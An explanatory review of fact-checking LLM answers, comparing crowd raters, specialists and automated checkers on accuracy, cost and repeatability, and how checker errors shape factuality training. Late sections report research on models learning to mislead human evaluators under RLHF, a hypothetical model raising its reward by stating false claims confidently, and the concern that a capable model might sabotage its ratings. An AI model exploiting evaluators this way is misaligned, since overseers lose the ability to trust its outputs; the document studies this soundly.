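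The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. Its steps were much like SAFE's, which partly inspired them. It copied the most useful quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on every sentence and discarded replies in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the model's verdict, and the model's confidence was the share of usable replies with that verdict. For example, if the model called a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 replies, its verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. Confidence couldn't fall below 50%, because the replies used only two verdicts.

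In the first round, 475 people from Prolific judged the same sentences, with an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence. The researchers had screened these raters for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and the model 87.7%.

A majority vote removes a rater's mistake only if most of the others avoid it. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right with probability

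$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.751^{k}\,0.249^{\,5-k} \approx 0.90.$$

The actual vote was about nine points lower, so raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 62%. The raters' majority vote decided the 280 sentences at or below it, about one in seven, and the model decided the other 1,638. The published figures are enough to calculate the accuracy of both the raters' vote and the model on those 1,638 sentences.

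| Sentences | Number | Model | Raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Confidence above 62% (calculated) | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combination uses the better judge in each group. Its gain over the model alone is the share of sentences that people judge, multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.713-0.605) \approx 0.016.$$

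The combination raises accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to the reported 89.3%. The gain is statistically significant but small, since it reduces the number of errors only from about 236 to about 205. About 125 of the remaining errors are sentences that the model got wrong with confidence above the threshold, so people never judged them. The other 80 or so are doubtful sentences that the raters' majority got wrong.

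### Evidence with and without a verdict

The model's output for a sentence includes search results and quotations that could help a rater even when the model's verdict is wrong. To find out which parts help, Jain and colleagues recruited again from the same pool of raters and formed ten groups of about 72, with people from the first round spread evenly across them. One group saw none of the model's output, and each of the others saw a different selection from it. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups.

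| What the raters saw | All 280 | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

A rater working alone would correct about 68 of the model's 111 errors in this group but overturn about 49 of its 169 correct verdicts, for a net gain of about 20 sentences. The majority vote in the first round gained about 30.

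Raters' overall accuracy rose significantly only when they saw the search results and quotations without the verdict. This help improved their accuracy on sentences that the model had judged correctly and did not lower it on the rest. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made raters much better on the sentences the model had judged correctly but much worse on the others, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Raters also followed the model's mistakes when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score. The verdict alone lowered their accuracy on sentences the model had misjudged, but the drop was not statistically significant.

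Warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent this. Nor did a separate test in which raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. Raters who worked alone scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be chance. Those who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters where the model was wrong. Low pay is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the crowd's errors on this task, though a larger bonus might have had more effect.

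One group saw two fact-checks of each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the group may have stopped paying attention to it.

To collect enough verdicts for a majority vote, the researchers reran the version with quotations and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, the study's best result. The earlier figure of 89.3% came from raters in the first round, while many raters in the new round had done the task before. Jain and colleagues concede that practice may explain part of the improvement.

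### What practice changed

A third round, again with raters from the same pool, tested the effect of practice more directly. Single raters without help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%.

| Round | Help | Single raters, all sentences | Majority, all sentences | Single raters, 280 doubtful sentences | Majority, 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 75.1% | 80.6% | not given | 71.3% |
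| Second | None | not given | not given | 67.3% | not given |
| Second | Quotations | not given | not given | 73.3% | not given |
| Second, repeated | Quotations | not given | not given | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Third | None | 82.7% | 85.8% | 74.1% | not given |
| Third | Everything, including verdicts and confidence | not given | not given | 70.0% | not given |

The quotations did not significantly improve practised raters' accuracy. Their majority vote combined with the model was 90.3% accurate without help and 90.5% accurate with the quotations. The fullest help, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced single raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and the combined accuracy to 88.9%.

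If practised raters reach 90.3% unaided, half of the two-point gain that the researchers credited to the quotations could have come from practice. Scores may also have improved because weaker raters were less likely to return, or because raters worked more slowly. Those in the third round completed only about half as many sentences an hour as those in the first, though most of them had extra material to read.

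The size of the panel also changes the result. The study's main text gives 80.6% for the first majority vote, but its appendix gives 84.7%, with no explanation for the difference. If the higher figure is right, practice improved single raters by more than seven points and the majority by only one, although the later panels were smaller (3.6 raters per sentence instead of 5.5). That would make sense if practice mainly reduced scattered mistakes by individual raters, since a majority vote already removes many of those.

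In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) at first had 7.3 answers per factual question from people working alone and about 3.2 from people with help. The larger panel voted more accurately because of its size, which made the help look worse than it was, so they removed the extra answers.

A crowd's accuracy depends on how much practice the raters have had and how many of them vote. On the same 1,918 sentences, it ranges from 75% to 86%. The freelancers who were less accurate than SAFE in 2024 mostly worked alone on a biography, and their accuracy reflects that arrangement. A better-organised crowd might have done better, although the freelancers' high agreement suggests that adding more of them under the same rules would have fixed few errors.

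### Labels, threshold and training

The reference labels also came from people. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority verdict became the label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and describe them as very accurate, but they don't report an error rate or adjudicate the sentences where the crowd and the model disagreed.

If the trained raters and the crowd made the same mistake and the model avoided it, the study counts the crowd as right and the model as wrong. Correcting one such label moves the comparison by two sentences, because the crowd loses one and the model gains one. The crowd led by about 30 on the doubtful sentences, so about 15 such labels would erase its lead, unless errors in the other direction offset them. Fifteen is only 5% of the group, which probably includes many debatable sentences, since the model's own replies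 were split on them. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed many planted errors in their own subjects, so training does not rule out mistakes of this kind.

The researchers acknowledge that their choice of threshold is a weakness. They picked 62% because it was among the best values on the same sentences they used to report the result, which tends to exaggerate a gain. Still, the combination beat the model alone for a range of thresholds below 74%, and 62% worked again with new human verdicts in the third round. However, that round reused the same sentences and model verdicts, so it tested the threshold only on new people.

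The researchers trained this model to check facts using demonstrations from people who had completed a detailed tutorial, and measured its confidence from dozens of attempts at each sentence. An untrained model, or one asked only once how sure it is, may produce a much less useful score.

### Calibration and separate mistakes

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right. Jain and colleagues found their model fairly well calibrated, and they say the method requires this.

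The model's confidence has to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. A checker that is right on 88% of sentences and reports 88% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which sentences to send to people. A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Shi and colleagues measured this for two newer models across a range of tasks and found 0.73 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Adjusting the scores to better match the models' accuracy did not necessarily raise these figures.

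A model can make the same mistake every time, so its repeated replies can agree and still be wrong. SAFE's searches about *City of God*, for example, kept returning the same misleading line. If fifty attempts all retrieved that line, they could agree on the wrong verdict with a confidence near 100%, and no person would see the claim. Shi and colleagues observed a similar failure in a task that involved deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. Sonnet's answers were unanimous and wrong on 39 cases that people judged correctly, so a rule based on agreement left all 39 with the model.

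The other condition is that people and the model make different mistakes. Let $A$ be 1 when the model is right and $H$ be 1 when the people are right. The two quantities that matter are the share of cases that people could correct and the share that they could spoil:

$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1).$$

A perfect rule would take whichever answer is right, and it would beat the better of the two judges by the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. If people and the model fail on the same cases, both quantities are zero and combining the judges gains nothing, however accurate each is. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with either model's (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' errors overlapped with each other (0.60). A crowd can therefore be a more useful second opinion than another model, even if that model is more accurate than the crowd, but only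 if the rule picks the right cases.

Two later studies suggest this is hard. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried several rules with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on eight sets of questions, setting the thresholds on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. Overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of cases, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. The researchers had planned the study to detect a gain as large as the one at Google DeepMind, so it was far too small to confirm one of 0.4 points.

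The result on factual questions was closer to the original. On 180 test questions that require a web search, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, or three more correct answers. On the tenth of questions where the model was least confident, it got six of 20 right, and the people's majority vote got nine right.

Shi and colleagues' larger test covered 3,957 cases from eight sets of tasks, only some of them factual. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations of task, signal and judge, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the model and the people. Jain, now at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to continue this work, led both follow-up studies, so they are not independent replications. However, a team has little reason to understate the value of its own method.

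### When people have nothing left to add

If a model is calibrated, people should check only the sentences where their accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. In the first round at Google DeepMind, people were right on about 71% of the doubtful sentences, so they should check a sentence with 60% confidence but not one with 80%. A better model could make this split unnecessary without being perfect, if it matched people's accuracy at every confidence level.

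The gain becomes too small to notice long before that point. If a better model left 3% of sentences in doubt instead of 15%, and people kept their 10.8-point lead on those sentences, they would add only 0.3 points.

Shi and colleagues' results on 240 factual search questions show how quickly this can happen. People working without help answered 80.4% of them correctly. The third column uses the best of three rules for choosing between the model's answer and the person's.

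| Model | Alone | With people, best rule | With people, perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.2% | 89.6% | 93.3% |

The same people added five points to Sonnet, the weaker model, and almost nothing to Gemini. Gemini alone also did better than Sonnet with people, so a developer would have gained more from changing the model than from hiring a crowd. People were right on about ten of the questions Gemini missed, but the best rule gained only one question. These figures come from short questions rather than claims from long answers, so they may not transfer exactly.

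Help from a model made people less useful in this test too. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, working without a search engine, their accuracy on the 240 questions fell from 80.4% to 53.3%. Across all the tasks, people who saw these answers were right on 20.6% of the cases that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people who worked alone. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, but the drop fits the earlier finding that raters follow a model's mistakes.

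Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved even if models become better raters. First, models are uneven and can fail unexpectedly on particular problems, and it may be harder for a model in training to exploit the weaknesses of people and a machine together than those of either alone. Second, people's preferences change, and only people can say what they want in a new situation. Third, a capable model might deliberately sabotage its ratings.

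The argument from values is weak for fact-checking, because whether a date is right doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The argument from ability is stronger, but the newer results show that it depends on finding the cases where people do better than the model. Trust matters most when a model checks answers from a closely related model, though crowd workers would offer little protection if they deferred to the checking model's verdicts.

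Jain and colleagues also point out that people will still be needed to train automated raters and to test them. In their own study, the model learned from human fact-checks, and the 87.7% measures its agreement with trained raters' labels. They expect human labels to become harder to collect as models improve, because fewer experts will give verdicts that are clearly better than the model's.

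## Cost, speed and repeatability

Developers who leave most checking to a model still have to pay people to train and test it. Published prices are hard to compare because some are per answer and others per claim, and a "claim" can be one small fact or a full sentence.

### Price per answer and price per claim

The table puts the main prices on one scale. Each row starts from published figures, and the rest follows by division.

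| Checker | Price per answer | Price per claim | Working time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, biographies (2023) | $4 | $0.12 | 15 seconds |
| Three professional annotators, Japanese answers | $86 | $7.50 | 9 minutes |
| PhD specialists, research reports | only samples checked | about $13 | about 25 minutes |
| FActScore estimator | $0.02 | $0.0005 | 1 second |
| BAFE | $0.07 | $0.0015 | 10 seconds |
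| SAFE | $0.49 | $0.011 | 39 seconds |
| DeepFact-Eval | depends on length | $1.16 | not published |

At the hourly rates that Min and colleagues paid, the time spent giving verdicts accounts for $2 to $3.50 of the $4 per biography. The rest presumably paid the workers who corrected the lists of claims, and the second worker on a tenth of the tasks.

Niwa and colleagues paid an annotation company about $14,600 for 294 hours of work, or roughly $50 an hour, so the annotators themselves probably earned less. The $7.50 bought three separate verdicts at $2.50 each, about 20 times the price of a freelancer's verdict. Most of the difference arose because each Japanese annotator spent about twelve times as long on a claim.

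The cost estimate for specialists is the roughest. Huang and colleagues estimate that the work took over 400 hours for 944 claims, and they paid the outside experts about $30 an hour. The cost estimate applies that rate to the researchers' own hours too, and includes the later audits.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues measured the cost and speed of the three cheapest checkers, using the prices of OpenAI's models and a commercial search service. The figures per claim are based on the assumption that the answers they timed were as long as the biographies in their accuracy test, which had about 44 claims each.

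Press reports of the 2024 comparison described SAFE as about 20 times cheaper than the freelancers, which implies about $0.20 an answer. At $0.49 an answer, SAFE is about eight times cheaper. Longer biographies may explain part of the higher cost, since the 2023 biographies averaged 34 claims. A more expensive model may explain the rest.

SAFE is slow and relatively expensive because it searches repeatedly and uses separate steps to rewrite each claim and check its relevance. Each claim takes eight model requests and five searches, so a biography with 44 claims needs about 350 model requests and 220 searches. BAFE runs at most one search per claim.

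### Labelling 10,000 biographies

At these rates, a developer would pay the following amounts to check 10,000 biographies. The last column assumes 100 freelancers, or 100 copies of the checker, working at once.

| Checker | Cost | Total working time | Time with 100 in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, one per biography | $40,000 | 1,390 hours | 14 hours |
| SAFE | $4,930 | 4,780 hours | 48 hours |
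| BAFE | $670 | 1,195 hours | 12 hours |

SAFE saves $35,000, but with its steps run one after another it takes 28.7 minutes to check a biography, while a freelancer took about eight. BAFE takes 7.2 minutes, slightly less than the freelancer. Automated checking is faster overall because a developer can run hundreds of copies at once, up to the limits that the model and search providers set.

Recruiting hundreds of raters is harder. Jain and colleagues sought 256 hours of work from each of ten groups of raters. After three days they had received an average of 185 hours per group, because no rater could join two groups and each group had only about 80 active members.

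The cost of running an automatic checker doesn't include the human labels needed to test it. For example, the three students' labels for the 18 biographies used to test BAFE cost about $450 if each student worked the full ten hours. BAFE could check about 6,700 biographies for the same amount. A developer pays for such a test once per checker, but needs a new one if the checker's model or the kind of text changes.

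### When the machine costs more than the crowd

Language models cost more than crowd annotators when the claims are harder to check. At DeepFact-Eval's price of $1.16 a claim, checking an answer with 30 claims costs about $35, almost nine times what the freelancers cost in 2023. Research reports can contain hundreds of claims, and checking 200 would cost $232.

For each claim, the model reads about 517,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes about 19,000. At the December 2025 prices that Huang and colleagues used, the reading makes up almost nine tenths of the cost. They counted only the charges for using the models, so search fees would be extra.

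The $35 is partly due to DeepFact-Eval counting a whole sentence as one claim. ChatGPT's 2023 biographies had about 4.4 small claims per sentence, so 30 small claims would fill about seven sentences and cost $8 to check, which is still twice the freelancers' price.

Checking related sentences together is cheaper because they often share evidence. Checking them in groups of ten lowers the price to $0.21 a sentence, but accuracy drops from 83.4% to 76.3%. Spending more does not always improve accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-Researcher, a rival agent, a larger search budget, its price rose from $0.18 to $0.28 a claim and its accuracy fell slightly.

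However, the freelancers could not have produced these verdicts for $4, because 15 seconds is not enough time to compare several papers. Specialists are suited to the job and cost around $13 a claim. DeepFact-Eval costs about an eleventh of that, which is still much more than the crowd. An automatic verdict costs about a hundred times as much for a research report as for a biography. For $4, a developer could have SAFE check eight biographies or DeepFact-Eval check three sentences of one report.

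The specialists' own work became cheaper with repetition. Their first, unaided round took 65.5% of the total effort. In the three audits that followed, they looked only at claims where a model disputed the label:

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Time per claim, relative to the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, unaided | 621 | 65.5% | 100% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 55% |
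| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 30% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 30% |

The audits together cost about half as much as the first round and cut the specialists' error rate on the hidden test claims from 39% to 9%. Huang and colleagues attribute the savings to a falling number of disputes and the specialists' growing familiarity with the reports. The audits had to start from the first round's labels, though that round looks like poor value on its own.

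### How many verdicts a person gives in an hour

In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, raters working without help judged 25.2 sentences an hour. The later averages were 14.2, 14.8 and 13.0 an hour.

The later averages come mostly from groups who were reading a model's output, and two of them cover only sentences on which the model was unsure, so these figures do not show that raters slowed down as they gained experience. Every form of help made raters slower, and a list of search results alone slowed them most. The prospect of a bonus for accuracy also slowed them. Only the first figure is for unaided work, and it comes from the least practised raters.

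The 475 raters in the first experiment gave about 20,000 verdicts, of which the researchers used about 10,500. They kept only each person's first 28, so that fast raters would not dominate the results. Counting only the verdicts used, an hour of paid work yielded about 13. A developer who only wanted labels could keep the rest, but would then rely more on the fastest raters.

Majority voting multiplies the time further. The first experiment averaged 5.5 verdicts per sentence, so each sentence took about 13 minutes of human work.

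### Running the same checker twice

An automated checker can give different verdicts on the same claim if the model's output is partly random, the search engine returns different pages, or the company behind either one has changed or withdrawn it.

Jain and colleagues' data allow an estimate of the randomness, because their model judged every sentence 50 times. About a third of the replies failed an automatic format check, so a single attempt would often have produced no usable verdict at all. Where the replies were usable, let $p$ be the share that gave the more common verdict. If replies are independent, two of them match with probability

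$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Two runs of the checker on the same sentence should give the same verdict about 90% of the time at 95% confidence, 62.5% at 75% confidence, and 53% at 62% confidence, which is barely better than chance. Of the 1,918 sentences, 611 (almost a third) had a confidence of 75% or less, so two runs should agree on them no more than about 62.5% of the time.

A majority vote over many replies is steadier than a single reply. If the model gives one verdict 60% of the time, a vote over 33 replies would pick that verdict about 88% of the time, and two such votes would match about 79% of the time. But repetition uses up the machine's cost advantage. Fifty runs of BAFE would cost $3.35 an answer, close to the freelancers' $4, and fifty runs of SAFE would cost almost $25. A developer could save money by repeating only the final verdict on the same search results, but this would hide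 any disagreement that came from the search.

Scores for a whole set of claims vary less between runs than verdicts on single claims do. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 nine times on their medical answers, the share of reported errors that the labels confirmed varied by only about one percentage point.

Search results are harder to keep constant than the model. The FActScore estimator avoids this problem by using a copy of English Wikipedia saved on 1 April 2023. Its LLaMA version runs on an open model, so anyone with the same files should get the same verdict. The step that splits answers into claims is harder to repeat because it used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company no longer offers. Researchers can reuse the published claims, but they cannot split a new answer in quite the same way. Lage and Ostermann's version of the method removes this dependence by using open models.

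SAFE and BAFE need a live search service, whose owner can change the ranking, raise the price or close access. Niwa and colleagues used a small open model with some randomness to write their search queries, so a second run could produce different queries and return different pages. They recorded the 10,011 pages the searches returned, of which the annotators cited 667. Another team can use this record to repeat the judging step without repeating the search.

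### Asking people twice

Three studies measured how often a second human check gave the same result. The checkers had different things in front of them the second time:

| Second check | What the checkers had | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two new annotators, 50 Japanese claims | The passage behind the first verdict | 94% |
| The same specialists, about a month later | Every model's verdict and reasons | 92.7% |
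| A second freelancer, 2023 biographies | The same task, with a new search of Wikipedia | 88% to 96% |

The first two figures are a poor measure of whether people would find the same evidence again, because the new Japanese annotators did not have to search and the specialists could see the arguments that had persuaded them before. Only the freelancers started from scratch, and the claims they were given were easier to check. A second freelancer with the same instructions may also repeat the first one's errors, as seems to have happened often in the 2023 data.

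Crowds also change over time. The accuracy of individual raters rose by more than seven points between Jain and colleagues' first and last waves, and the researchers attributed part of the gain to practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. A developer that hires from a shared pool therefore cannot tell from its own records how experienced the workers are. The gain between waves is larger than many of the differences that studies report between checkers.

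To compare this year's crowd with last year's, a developer therefore needs either a new unaided group, like the one in that last wave, or a set of test claims that stays secret and unchanged.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

A crowd worker can now paste a claim into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The freelancers' 2023 instructions limited them to Wikipedia, but an employer can't easily enforce such a rule on people working from home. Jain and colleagues let raters do any online research and did not report accuracy separately for those who consulted a language model. Growing use of chatbots could account for some of the improvement between the two waves, though practice is the simpler explanation and the data are not enough to tell the two apart.

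Copying from a chatbot would make a crowd look better to an employer by the usual measures, accuracy and agreement. If raters are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another, two of them agree on 62.5% of sentences. If 30% of raters instead copy a chatbot that is right 88% of the time and gives them all the same answers, average accuracy rises to about 79% and agreement to about 69%.

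The labels do harm when they are used to test an automated checker. If the checker runs on the same model as the chatbot, or one with similar weaknesses, some of the "human" labels will repeat the checker's mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct. The employer would also be paying $0.12 for a verdict that costs about a cent from SAFE.

The 2023 and the Japanese instructions required workers to point to a passage. When Jain and colleagues hired people to write example fact-checks for training, a program rejected any quotation that did not appear word for word in the search results. These rules let someone else check the verdict without knowing how the worker reached it, but they do not prove that a person did the work, because a chatbot can also supply a genuine quotation.

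### What to record

A verdict is repeatable only if another person or program can judge the same claim on the same evidence under the same rules. For each verdict, Niwa and colleagues record the date, the link and the quoted passage, and they publish the list of approved sources. This gives a second checker most of the information needed to judge claims that a passage can settle.

An annotator who finds that the evidence doesn't settle a claim has no decisive passage to quote, and the same problem arises with claims that something has not happened. To repeat either kind of verdict, a checker needs a copy of every page the first checker had, saved at the time, because linked pages change and disappear.

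The remaining items depend on who or what did the checking:

| For every verdict | For an automated checker | For people |
|---|---|---|
| The claim as the checker saw it, with any context | Model name and dated version | How the employer recruited and tested them |
| Date of the verdict and the date it applies to | Prompts and randomness settings | Instructions, pay and time per claim |
| Search terms, search service and region | Number of runs and the verdict from each | Earlier practice and permitted tools |
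| Full text of the pages returned | Limits on searches and on text read | Each person's verdict, before any vote |

Another team that has the individual verdicts, not just the final label, can combine them by a different rule without paying for the work again.

Labels that people revise also need version numbers, like those Huang and colleagues give their benchmark. Otherwise, if an audit corrected the labels between two tests, a checker could appear to improve even though its verdicts had stayed the same.

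## Verdicts as a training signal

When a checker's verdict on the same claim varies randomly from run to run, it does limited harm in training, because a model learns from thousands of verdicts and random mistakes mostly average out. But if the checker consistently misjudges one kind of claim, the model learns to make that kind of claim more or less often, whether or not it is true.

### From verdicts to preferences and rewards

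Developers use verdicts in two main ways. One is preference training, in which the model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores each one, and the developer pairs the answers, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this without human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. A small Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and an automated checker based on FActScore measured what share of each biography's claims Wikipedia supported. Each person's ten biographies make 45 pairs, so all 296 people could yield up to 13,320 pairs before ties are removed.

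They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training writes an answer, $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the model it started from, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the starting model. The formula does not include the size of the difference in scores, so a pair that differs by one claim counts as much as a pair that differs by ten.

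In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and the checker's score becomes a reward $r(x,y)$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Recent work on factuality mostly uses an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average.

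The checker has to be fast enough to keep up with training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by sending the requests for all sentences and claims in parallel to a pool of 32 processors.

### How a checker's errors can reverse a preference

Both methods depend on comparing answers to the same question, so a checker's errors matter when they change that comparison. In an invented example, answer A has ten true claims, four of them obscure, while answer B has nine well-known true claims and one false one, so A is better. The table gives the average number of claims that four imaginary checkers would accept.

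| Checker | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 9 | A |
| Rejects half of the obscure true claims | 8 | 9 | B |
| Accepts half of the false claims | 10 | 9.5 | A |
| Errs at random on 10% of all claims | 9 | 8.2 | A |

The second and fourth checkers each make two mistakes in 20 claims on average, but only the second trains the model to prefer the answer with the error. Collecting more pairs would not help, because every similar pair would reinforce the same wrong preference.

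Random error cannot do this on average. If a checker gets every claim wrong with probability $e$, the earlier formula for its estimate of an answer's factual precision $p$ simplifies to

$$e + (1-2e)\,p,$$

and the expected gap between two answers is

$$(1-2e)(p_A - p_B).$$

The gap shrinks as $e$ grows but keeps its sign until $e$ reaches 50%. Single comparisons can still go wrong. With an error rate of 20%, A would score higher than B in about 53% of comparisons, tie in 21%, and score lower in 26%. Over thousands of pairs, training would still favour A, though more slowly.

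The reversal happens because the second checker treats two kinds of true claim differently. If it accepted only 60% of all true claims, obscure or not, and no false ones, A would still win by 6 to 5.4. Suppose it accepts every well-known truth, a share $t$ of the obscure ones and a share $u$ of the false ones. A scores $6 + 4t$ and B scores $9 + u$, so A stays ahead only if

$$t > \frac{3+u}{4}.$$

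A checker that catches every false claim must therefore accept more than 75% of the obscure truths. If it accepts half of the false claims, it must accept more than 87.5% of the obscure truths. Accepting false claims does not change the order by itself, but it makes rejecting obscure truths more harmful.

Earlier comparisons of Wikipedia and search extracts as evidence found that many checkers reject true claims missing from the source they use. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to leave out the details that are hardest to look up.

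Some methods train on sentences instead of whole answers. *Mask-DPO* (2025), for instance, trains the model only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. When the verdicts are accurate, this avoids penalizing true statements in the worse answer. If the second checker supplied the verdicts and each sentence held one claim, the method would train the model against the two true claims in A that the checker rejected, and leave A's other eight claims alone. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a way to correct existing pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one. This also relies on factuality labels, so a biased checker could overturn a person's correct preference for A.

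### Raters whom a model can persuade

The lenient rater in the table looks harmless only because its chance of missing a false claim doesn't depend on the wording. But Prolific workers underreported errors in texts with an assertive tone. Suppose a rater misses half of the false claims that are stated plainly and all of those stated confidently. Rewriting B's false claim in a confident tone would then raise B's score from 9.5 to 10, as much as correcting the claim would, and a model can do this without knowing the right fact.

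Training on human approval has taught models to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies this in question answering and programming, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for people's judgements. It proposes that models learn to mislead because the reward is imperfect and training exploits the evaluators' weaknesses. To test this, the researchers instead rewarded the model only if its answer matched the correct one or its program passed every test. Human approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong output then rose much less than under the imperfect reward.

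Training for correctness did not always make a model's output easier for people to judge. On the questions, training did not reward better explanations, so they were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

The experiment supports the idea that the reward, rather than the training method itself, caused the misleading behaviour, but its remedy doesn't transfer directly to long factual answers. A program has tests and a question can have an answer key, but nobody has a complete list of the true statements that a biography could contain. An automated checker can replace the persuadable rater, but it makes systematic errors of its own.

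### Labelling pairs with a fact-checking agent

Findeis and colleagues tried a middle course, in which a language model compares two answers but can call on a fact-checker first. For each answer, the model decides whether checking would help. If so, a tool based on SAFE checks the answer's claims, running up to three web searches per claim by default. The model then uses the question, both answers and any results to choose the better answer. The researchers left out SAFE's relevance check so that the model could decide which facts matter when it makes this choice.

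The test set was the 100 pairs of LongFact answers with planted errors described earlier. GPT-4o mini wrote both answers in each pair, and the researchers changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one of them. They corrected any obvious mistakes they saw in the other.

The agent matched the reference labels on 80% or 81% of pairs, and people matched them on 77%, excluding ties. The agent raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 63% to 81% when the model had a one-line instruction, but only from 78% to 80% when it had detailed instructions. Giving GPT-4o a search tool without the agent's other steps produced no notable improvement and often led to replies that the researchers' program couldn't read.

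If the errors were random, the formula above would roughly show how these rates affect training. An annotator who chooses the wrong answer 19% of the time would preserve 62% of the average signal. People are wrong on about 28% of pairs when their ties are settled by coin toss, so they would preserve 44%. A developer using people could still learn the same thing, but would need more pairs.

The test provides little evidence about whether the agent's errors are random. Both answers in a pair came from the same model with almost no randomness, so they probably contained many of the same true claims. An agent that rejected true but obscure claims would have marked down both answers and might still have chosen correctly. Pairs like A and B, in which the more detailed answer is also the more accurate one, would reveal this bias.

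A second limit is that the agent can lower agreement on tasks other than factual questions, by up to two percentage points in tests by Findeis and colleagues. In nine of 30 sampled failures, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. It sometimes fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and picked the more accurate one when it should have picked the refusal. The researchers recommend using each tool only on the narrow range of tasks where it clearly helps, and using model judges alongside human judgement, not in place of it.

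### What training on factuality scores has achieved

In early work, Tian and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on pairs ranked by the Wikipedia-based checker. The average number of correct claims in its biographies rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and the number of incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. The share of claims that were wrong was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than with the standard chat version of Llama 2, which developers had trained on human preferences. The trained models also wrote simpler sentences in a less conversational tone, and one set of biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

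The same checker supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the model could have learned to raise its scores without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people through Prolific, gave them the relevant Wikipedia article and asked them to count the facts and errors in a Llama 1 model's answers from before and after training.

| Answers | Judge | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
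|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | Automated checker | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
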